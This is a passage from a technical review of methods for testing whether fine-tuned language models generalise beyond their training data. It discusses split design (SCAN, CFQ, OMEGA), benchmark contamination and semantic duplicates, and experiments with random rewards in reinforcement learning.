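| *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* | Mathematics | Programming, planning, conversation and others | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Mathematics, programming or Countdown | Mostly other subjects | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Mathematics | Twelve general reasoning benchmarks | No |

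A result in the last three rows cannot answer a question about the first three. For example, Ren and colleagues' benchmarks did not include Countdown with more numbers.

The original claim's central observation held up. Lin and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both repeated the card experiment and again found that ordinary SFT, with a fixed prompt and short answers, ends with poor OOD accuracy on the same rule. Defenders of the claim can also argue that RL is still needed, because the SFT models that matched or beat it in two of the replies learned mainly from the output of RL-trained models.

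Critics can argue that the failure is not inherent to SFT. Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT loss and changed only the data, which raised accuracy on the 2025 study's card values from 6% to 89%. Earlier experiments that used no RL support the same conclusion. Enström and colleagues trained a single-step system on demonstrations, and it was nearly perfect on logic problems sampled differently from those in training. Zhou and colleagues' small networks learned to add numbers longer than any they were trained on.

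None of these comparisons repeats the multiplication experiment with rewards instead of demonstrations, so they do not show whether RL on small products would have taught GPT-3 to solve larger ones. The five-card game is the closest test because it keeps the rule and makes the problem bigger. Adding one card cut Qwen's accuracy from 96% to 29% after the best SFT and from 93% to 22% after RL.

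## Kinds of novelty and how to build a split

The tests in the dispute over demonstrations and rewards changed different things, such as the number of cards or the names of the moves. Anyone who builds a test has to decide what to keep the same as in training and what to change, because a wrong solution fails only if the test changes something the solution depends on.

The table shows this for a model trained on products of two numbers up to 999, drawn uniformly and written in the form "749 × 458 =".

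| What changes | Example of a test | Wrong solution it can expose | Wrong solution it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Held-out products up to 999 × 999 | A table of stored answers | A method that works only up to 999 |
| Size | 4837 × 6291 | A method tied to three-digit numbers | A method that breaks on rare patterns, such as very long chains of carries |
| Combination of parts | 3 × 54, if training products carried out of the units column or the tens column but never both | Matching to stored stretches of calculation | A method that works only up to 999 |
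| Sampling | Factors drawn by length, so that one problem in nine is as small as 7 × 8 | A habit that suits the training mix, such as always writing five or six digits | A table of stored answers, if training included nearly every small product |
| Rule | 7 × 49 in base twelve, with the base stated in the prompt (answer 293) | Recall of base-ten products regardless of the prompt | A base-ten table, with conversion before and after |
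| Wording | "458 crates hold 749 eggs each. How many eggs are there?" | Dependence on the × sign | A table of stored answers, if the numbers are familiar |
| Strategy | 999 × 748, with room for one line of working | Long multiplication applied to everything | A trick memorised for 999 that the model cannot adapt to 998 |

The sampling test works because about 94% of the products in this training set have five or six digits, so a model can still do well on similar problems if it treats every product as having five or six digits. The test needs only a second problem generator, and it exposed the shortcuts in SimpleLogic. In the strategy test, the quick way to multiply 748 by 999 is to subtract 748 from 748,000.

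Changing one thing at a time helps identify why a model fails. If every test problem is both longer than the training problems and worded differently, a failure could come from either change. Testing short and long problems in both the original and the new wording takes four test sets, but it separates the two causes.

Even a random split can put test answers in the training set, because problems such as 749 × 458 and 458 × 749 have the same answer. If a random 80% of ordered pairs go into training, about 80% of the test problems will have their reversed form there, and a lookup that ignores order will solve them. Keeping both orders on the same side of the split prevents this.

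### When a failure counts as evidence

A failed test is evidence against a model only if the training data, the prompt and what the base model can be expected to know together determine the right answer. Otherwise, even a model that had learned everything it could from the data would fail.

No finite dataset strictly meets this condition, because many functions fit any set of examples. In practice, the condition means that only one simple rule fits the examples, and that every piece the rule needs has appeared in training or in the prompt.

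Testers can check a doubtful case in two ways. They can give the training examples and the prompt to a competent person who has not been told the rule, and see whether that person finds the intended answer. They can also add a little of the missing information to the training data. If the score jumps, the model probably lacked information more than ability.

### SCAN and CFQ

Many of today's splits go back to SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands in simplified English that Lake and Baroni (2017) built for *Generalization without Systematicity*. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard for machine translation, and compared three splits.

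On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Even with 4% of the commands in training, accuracy was about 93%.

In the length split, the networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When Lake and Baroni prevented it from ending its answers too early, accuracy rose to 60.2%, so stopping too early caused a large part of the errors but not all of them.

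In the new-word split, one command appeared in the training data only on its own. When that command was "jump", the training data still had "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of phrase, but the best network got only 1.2% of the phrases with "jump" right. When the command was "turn left", the best network got 90.3% right. Accuracy was higher because the action of turning left also occurs in training commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained on it in many contexts.

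Lake and Baroni argued that the length split was fair because the training data included every word and modifier in the longer commands. They were less sure about "jump", because a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added phrases with "jump" to the training data. Eight different phrases raised accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands to 38.3%, and 32 raised it to 88.4%. Missing evidence therefore explains part of the original failure. But a learner that had found the rule for "twice" and had only to learn that "jump" is a verb should not have needed dozens of examples.

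Researchers soon questioned how much SCAN measured. Hupkes and colleagues describe a 2018 follow-up in which the SCAN team criticised its own splits, tested new arrangements of familiar words instead, and reached the same overall conclusion. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a network with a specialised design did much better on the "jump" split.

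Each of SCAN's splits rests on one intuition about what makes a command new. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) measures novelty instead. Its dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who made them, and the task is to translate each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which ones it used for each question. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and their combinations compounds. In multiplication, the atoms might be one-digit products and carries, and the compounds might be sequences of steps that combine them.

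A good split has nearly the same atoms in training and testing but very different compounds. To measure this, they score the overlap between two distributions with a formula known as the Chernoff coefficient. If item $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the training set and a share $q_i$ of the test set, the overlap is

$$S_a(p,q)=\sum_i p_i^{\,a}\,q_i^{\,1-a}$$

This is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The atom divergence and the compound divergence are

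$$\mathcal D_A=1-S_{0.5}(p_{\text{atoms}},\,q_{\text{atoms}}),\qquad \mathcal D_C=1-S_{0.1}(p_{\text{compounds}},\,q_{\text{compounds}})$$

Because the exponent for compounds is low, compound divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in the training set than on how often. Suppose two compounds are equally frequent in the test set. If the training set has them in proportions of 90% and 10%, the divergence is only 0.04, but if the rarer one is missing, it rises to 0.46.

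An algorithm then builds the split by adding examples alternately to the training and test sets, each time picking one that keeps both divergences near their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raised the compound divergence to about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for a split of CFQ by output length.

Three kinds of network, each trained on about 96,000 questions, got 97–99% right on a random split and 15–19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. Over a series of splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11–22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reported that the relationship also held for networks designed to generalise compositionally.

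These scores come from small networks trained from scratch and don't indicate how current language models would perform. Both datasets have also been public for years, so they were probably in a current model's pretraining data, which would make a high score hard to interpret. The method is still useful and applies to any task, including multiplication, with a generator that records which rules it used.

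### Controlled shifts with strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of pretraining by inventing a task and training networks only on that task. The networks transform short strings of letters. The operation F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the network writes the intermediate string before the answer.

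The team changed the task, the length and the format separately. Some of the task results, in per cent, were:

| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Correct working | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0 | 100 |
| F2 F3, F3 F2, F2 F2 | F3 F3 | 100 | 9.2 |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0 | 0 |

F3 reverses the string. The test in the top row is fair because training included both operations in both positions. The network still failed almost completely, taking the first step correctly and then giving a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues think it copied the most similar pattern from training. They trace its few successes to strings such as ANAN, for which F1 and F2 give the same result. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or 0.006%, which matches the score.

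The 100% in the next row does not show that the network learned to follow the new order. It ignored that order and repeated its training routine, but its answers were still right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. The mistake was visible only in its intermediate steps. When the team used reversing and shifting, which give different results depending on the order, the score fell to zero. A multiplication test can hide the same failure, because a model that always takes the factors in one order will never get a wrong answer for that reason.

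The paper also tests the networks on an operation that never appeared in training. They scored 0%, but this isn't evidence about reasoning, because the label "F2" has no meaning until an example supplies one, so the right answer was undetermined. When examples of the unseen operations were added to the training data, accuracy rose quickly once they made up about 0.015% of it.

The length test raises a similar doubt. Networks trained only on four-letter strings got every four-letter problem right and none with two, three, five or six letters. They added or dropped letters to fit the familiar length. But because every training string had four letters, "write four letters" fit the data as well as the intended rule did. Zhou and colleagues' counting networks failed in the same way after training on a single length. Zhao and colleagues found that packing the training text so that it exposed the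 network to a range of lengths improved the results.

For the format test, the team inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, and insertions lowered it the most. Some of these prompts may not have a determined answer either. Deleting a P from APPL leaves APL, and if the expected answer is still the one for APPL, no solver can recover it.

A May 2026 revision of the paper partly answers the objection that tiny networks trained from scratch on letter strings are weak evidence about large pretrained models. The networks trained from scratch now range from 62,000 to three billion parameters, and the team also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, neither model solved any problems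 with one operation, and the better model solved 0.26% of problems with three. With 5% noise in the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B.

So the failures are not limited to small networks, but the fine-tuning data were as narrow as before, with a fixed number of operations and a fixed layout. These results show how narrow fine-tuning affects a capable model, which is relevant to task-specific datasets. They do not support the suggestion that chain-of-thought reasoning in general is a mirage.

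The paper's theorem does not support it either. It bounds the expected loss on the test distribution by

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ measures the distance between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If all training strings have four letters and all test strings have five, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss. It would hold for a model that failed every test problem and for one that solved them all.

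### Taller towers, hand-drawn pictures and changed arithmetic

A lower score on larger problems can also mean that those problems are harder in general. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (*Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, 2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 computer-generated pictures of block towers, labelled as stable or unstable. Models trained on towers of two to four blocks judged new towers of those heights correctly 68–83% of the time. Their accuracy declined on towers of five to seven blocks but stayed above that of the base models, which were near chance.

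The team also trained models directly on the taller towers, and these did no better on tall towers than the models trained on short ones. People did worse on tall towers too, getting 71% right with three blocks and 56% with seven. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from tall towers being harder, and what the models learned from short towers did transfer. Without the models trained on tall towers for comparison, the decline would have looked like a partial failure to generalise.

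Transfer to other kinds of novelty was much weaker. On photographs of real towers with two to four blocks, the larger model trained on short towers was above chance only for four-block towers. It also did poorly on the related question of whether other blocks in a pyramid would fall if the red one were not there.

*TURTLEAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026) gives a cleaner example of a changed surface, similar to the crates of eggs but with pictures and a much larger training set. Models must write a program that draws a given geometric figure. After fine-tuning on 738,126 synthetic examples, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL solved 35% of 102 exercises from a school programming platform, up from 12%. Most of the gain disappeared when the team copied the same 102 figures by hand, even though the correct programs stayed the same. The model solved seven of the hand-drawn versions after fine-tuning,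 compared with eight before. Two smaller models gained about seven points on the hand-drawn figures, compared with 18 and 27 on the clean ones.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) alters the rules of simple arithmetic in nine ways, for example by negating every result or by exchanging two digits throughout. The model has to infer the alteration from solved examples in the prompt. To see whether this skill can be taught, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on eight of the alterations and tested it on the ninth, holding out each in turn. Accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the held-out rule was negation, changed by only 0.4 points for arithmetic with remainders, and fell by 25.5 points for exchanged digits.

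Since the held-out rule is new, this tests a general ability to infer rules, which is broader than transfer within one rule. It also makes the fairness condition harder to meet, because several rules may fit the examples in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. In a sample prompt where 1 and 7 are swapped, one example is 10 × 3 = 210. That is correct if the swap applies only to the question, but the paper's definition also applies it to the result, which would give 270.

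The question in that prompt is 11 + 77, and the answer is 88 with or without the exchange, so a model that ignored the new rule would still answer correctly. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions in the test sets. Stating the rule in words removes most of the ambiguity. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B got 29% right from eight examples and 64% from a stated rule without examples, so much of its difficulty was in working out which rule the testers meant.

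### Matched families in OMEGA

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied three kinds of novelty to harder mathematics. The team wrote about 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Each generator produces problems that call for one main method, at graded levels of complexity, so the team could pair every training family with a test family that differs in a chosen way.

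In the exploratory pairs, the method stays the same and the problem gets bigger. A model might train on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and then be tested on a twelve-sided figure. In the compositional pairs, the model trains on two skills separately and the test problem needs both.

In the transformative pairs, the problem looks familiar but the method learned in training becomes far too slow. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can do case by case. The test problem is to count words of length $n$ made from three letters, each available $n-1$ times. Listing cases no longer works, but without the limit there would be $3^n$ words, and only the three that repeat one letter $n$ times exceed it, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

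For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning (RL) on 1,000 problems and compared it with the same model before training. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Setting | New problems of the trained kind | Out-of-distribution (OOD) problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic-grid puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory, geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Compositional | Large for most single skills, up to nearly +70 | Mostly between 0 and about +6, with a best result of +15 |
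| Transformative, matrix rank | +56 | −30 |
| Transformative, other settings | Mostly gains | Near zero, with a best result of +10 |

The exploratory results include a clear case of transfer, in which training on the two easiest levels of logic-grid puzzles helped greatly with harder ones. In the 2023 experiment, fine-tuned GPT-3 failed on the same type of puzzle when the grids grew. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

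The gains disappeared as problems got harder. On greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%. At the higher levels, RL may have had too few successful attempts to learn from. A thousand problems is also very few for task-specific fine-tuning, so OMEGA does not show what training on a million would do.

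Sun and colleagues attribute the compositional results to a failure to integrate skills the model had mastered. That is plausible where both skills were strong, but accuracy on one skill, matching patterns in strings of letters, reached only 22% after training. A model that weak on one skill will fail most problems that require it.

Some combinations may also need a skill that none of their parts teaches. In one example, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots, so finding the real roots of both polynomials does not reveal it. A solver could apply the usual whole-number method to polynomials, but neither set of training problems demonstrates that. The model might know how to do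 this from pretraining, but if it does not, its failure is weak evidence about whether it can combine skills.

The transformative problems are fair in that they have determined answers, but the training data contain no hint of the new method. A failure shows that training did not lead the model to find a new method, but not whether the model learned the old one properly. A correct answer may not mean that the model found the new method, either. In the setting with the ten-point gain, Sun and colleagues read the solutions and found that the model was still using the familiar method, on variants simple enough for it to work.

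The matrix problems gave the most worrying result. The base model solved 70% of the transformative version, and training on the conventional version cut this to about 40%. The training made the model much better at one method and less likely to use another that it could already use.

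## Checking that the test problems are unseen

A split keeps the test problems out of the fine-tuning data, but they may still appear in the pretraining data, an overlap that researchers call contamination. For example, if the pretraining corpus included a web page with the product 749 × 458, the base model may have memorized the answer even though the experimenter held that problem out of fine-tuning.

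Contamination can make transfer look smaller or larger than it is. If the base model already recalls the answers, it starts with a high score, which leaves little room for a gain. If it has stored the answers but rarely gives them, perhaps because the answer format is unfamiliar, it may start giving them after fine-tuning, and the gain will look like transfer.

### Copies, paraphrases and semantic duplicates

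Test problems can turn up in training data in different forms. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. These examples come from their search:

| Form | Test problem | Training item |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A ZebraLogic logic-grid puzzle | The same puzzle, word for word |
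| Paraphrase | Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. How many does Alice get? | The same game with the rules rewritten as a list |
| Semantic duplicate | Find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string | Find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers |

In the last row, a program for the training problem also solves the test problem, although they look unrelated, if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, because the difference then becomes a sum. A semantic duplicate shares a test item's underlying problem or solution but not its wording, and a paraphrase is the most obvious kind. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on semantic duplicates "soft contamination".

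A duplicate does not always give the model a correct solution. The training item in the last row gives 11 as the answer for the list 2, 4, −3, 5, although the largest sum is 8. The program attached to the rewritten cake game reports that Alice eats no cakes when there is only one. Even a correct item may have no effect. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work which found that models can memorise a test item without exploiting it.

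### Searching the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for close matches to two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python tasks) and CodeForces (competition problems). They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search covered all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A language model then judged up to 100 matches per test problem from each of five datasets, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

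They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. They consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data. The judge also missed some duplicates. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, it missed up to 30% of some kinds.

The judge also wrongly accepted about 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, 99% of problems would get at least one false match from 100 unrelated candidates. The second model should have removed many of these false matches. The MBPP result also doesn't depend on them, because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems.

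The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems, so the 76% figure depends more on how deep the search went and what counts as a duplicate. Of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, 63% were different problems solved by the same algorithm, and only 15% were nearly word for word the same.

### What filters remove

Developers usually remove test items from training data by looking for shared text, often a shared n-gram (a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens). Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed. The most effective filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for matching strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

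Filters that look for copied text can miss duplicates that are written differently. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a Python function that gives the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function in another programming language with no description.

Training on paraphrases of test problems, even without the originals, can raise scores a lot. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test items matched GPT-4 on three popular benchmarks. It also describes false positives, in which an n-gram filter matches two different multiple-choice questions because they have the same answer options.

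Simple filters still find real mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 problems in a logic test shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data. The test problems and the training data came from the same pool, which the researchers had assumed was only for evaluation, so their original check skipped it. Removing the shared problems changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

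Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that the Olmo team has since corrected. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies, but the gain is small for a model that had trained on about half the test puzzles.

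Text matching is still used. *K2-Horizon*, a November 2026 report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared 8-grams that matched at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. Even a share this small could matter, because 0.026% of ten million documents is 2,600, more than the number of problems in many benchmarks.

Some developers now search for duplicates by meaning as well as by shared text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines text matching with a semantic check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing suspect test items changed a small model's scores little on most benchmarks. This is some evidence that contamination mattered little there, but the developers searched only the fine-tuning data by meaning. They checked the pretraining data only for shared text, so semantic duplicates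 could have remained.

### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on the original problems from both halves and on a related benchmark. From MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, they used murder mysteries with two suspects each. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

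| Benchmark | Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
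| MBPP | No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on one half of MuSR helped just as much with the other half. Training on texts with similar embeddings that were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

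The evidence that the gains stop there is weak, as they acknowledge. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, while random guessing would score about 24%. A model could improve at murder mysteries in general and still fail on puzzles that are much too hard for it. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

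Only MBPP had a closely related benchmark for comparison, HumanEval, which is also a set of short Python tasks. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, compared with 7.2 points on the other half of MBPP, so in this case the gain was not limited to MBPP.

A second experiment mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each of 125 problems, into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes, Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on the other half of the problems, which had no duplicates in the set, compared with 51.0% after the same training without any duplicates. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points in the same comparison. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a natural rate of duplication, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose tasks are common programming exercises. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR problems.

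### Whether gains on the other half are transfer

The gains on the other half are real generalisation, because the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of those problems. But the two halves came from a random split, so the problems in the second half were in-distribution, with no stated difference from the training problems. Gains on them are therefore not the kind of transfer at issue here.

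This distinction matters for the MuSR mysteries. A program builds each story from a tree of facts about means, motive, opportunity and suspicious behaviour. A model might learn how this program distinguishes the murderer from the innocent suspect, and then solve most of its mysteries without getting any better at other detective stories. That would be enough for someone who only needs to solve mysteries from this program, but the model's MuSR score would be inflated as a measure of reasoning.

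A further test of transfer could use longer mysteries, or ones with three suspects, if the aim is to see whether the model learned the program's own way of marking guilt. Testing whether it learned deduction from stories in general would require stories from other sources. Spiesberger and colleagues tried only this second kind of test, and the puzzles they used were too hard for the model.

Not all such training should be called contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) calls it all contamination, counting two random splits of the same benchmark as "domain-level contamination". By that standard, almost every ordinary test on held-out data is contaminated. The definition of a semantic duplicate is similarly too broad for tasks with a single rule. If a training item counts as a duplicate whenever learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, every four-digit multiplication problem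 is a duplicate of every three-digit one.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, take the opposite view, that a model is generalising when it applies a familiar arithmetic procedure to a new problem, however many similar problems it has seen. This seems right for multiplication. It would be more useful to count a multiplication problem as seen only if the training data gives away its particular answer, as 458 × 749 does for 749 × 458. The train-test split can then control how much the other training problems differ from the test problems.

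Training on a task can still make comparisons between models misleading. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, mainly because the older models improved more.

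Memorised test items probably do not explain the original gap between newer and older models. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently received more training on that format. The gain from task-specific fine-tuning therefore depends partly on how much similar training the base model has already had.

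### Random rewards and Qwen

In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The same training barely improved the scores of Llama models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen models had memorised the test problems.

One study gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general Qwen2.5-7B model continued with the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect *n*-th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion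 rate was zero on LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen many MATH-500 problems. The newer Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems and ten of the 30 from the 2024 AIME contest, but none from 2025. Ren and colleagues found that training this model on Countdown raised its MATH-500 and 2024 AIME scores, but some of that improvement could be better recall. Comparing two training methods on the same base model reduces the problem, but one method may still improve recall of memorized answers more than the other.

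Wu and colleagues tested RL on problems that Qwen could not have memorised, with a program they wrote to build random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for expressions with five and ten steps. Rewards based on the correct answer produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse.

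Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH-500. But the new test differed from MATH-500 in other ways too. Many answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so the researchers replaced the usual all-or-nothing reward with one that gives partial credit:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

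Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 201 when the correct one is 200 gets a reward of about 0.50. Random rewards may have failed because the problems were new or because long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of task.

Format also explains some of the gains from RL on MATH-500. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the official chat format and 72.2% without it. RL could therefore raise the score just by improving how the model handles the format.

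Later work is divided on whether such training works by bringing out stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internal layers and supports this explanation. Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards on freshly generated word problems, which stored answers cannot easily explain. They trained an OLMo-2 model from an early point in its mid-training, a later stage of pretraining that uses more carefully selected data. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points, with four of eight runs ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, and random rewards lowered the average score when training started from some other points in mid-training.

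In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The training data contained no problems to recall or learn from, so the training must have led the model to use a skill it already had. The MATH-500 completions remain good evidence of contamination, but contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards.

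### Remedies

The simplest remedy for a task like multiplication is to generate new test problems. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers. Even if a training corpus contained the products of a billion of these pairs, a randomly chosen pair would have about a one in eight million chance of being among them. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large corpus could contain most of them.

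Scores can be comparable across different sets of new problems. O'Brien and colleagues generated tests with altered arithmetic rules, and the standard deviation of a model's average score across five random versions of a test was at most 2.9 points. However, generating new problems does not guarantee that they are a new kind of problem. MuSR and ZebraLogic are both generated benchmarks, and fine-tuning on part of each improved scores on the rest. Mao and colleagues also note that generating a problem from a template cannot prove that the problem is absent from a large corpus.

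When a program cannot generate new problems, researchers can use tests published after the model's training data were collected. This rules out copies of the test itself, but a new contest problem may have the same solution as an old one. New tests also go out of date, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that people have to keep updating them by hand. A lower score on a newer test does not prove contamination, because the newer test may be harder. Private tests stay useful for longer if their owners keep them secret, but outsiders cannot check their quality or search for duplicates.

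Testers with access to the training data can measure how similar each test problem is to its closest training item and report accuracy separately for each band of similarity. If accuracy is high only in the top band, the model may depend on close matches. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, under 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those above 0.8. But embedding similarity mostly reflects topic and wording. The problems 749 × 458 and 749 × 459 may have almost identical embeddings, although a model that has memorized one answer still has to calculate the other. Difficulty can also distort the comparison. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so accuracy could be lower in the bottom band because the problems there are harder.

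Similarity bands and searches for duplicates both require open training data, which few models have. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it. Even with open data, a full search takes a lot of computation. Embedding 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its fine-tuning data took two days on eight processors, so embedding everything would take about 200 days on the same hardware. Training a small network from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did, avoids the search, but the result is weak evidence about pretrained models.

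## Baselines, checkpoints and measures

Suppose testers fine-tune a model on three-digit multiplication, then test it on five-digit multiplication problems that weren't in the training data. Its score shows transfer only if it is higher than the base model's. To interpret any gain, testers can also compare the model with one fine-tuned on an equal amount of unrelated data and one fine-tuned on five-digit multiplication.

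### Three models for comparison

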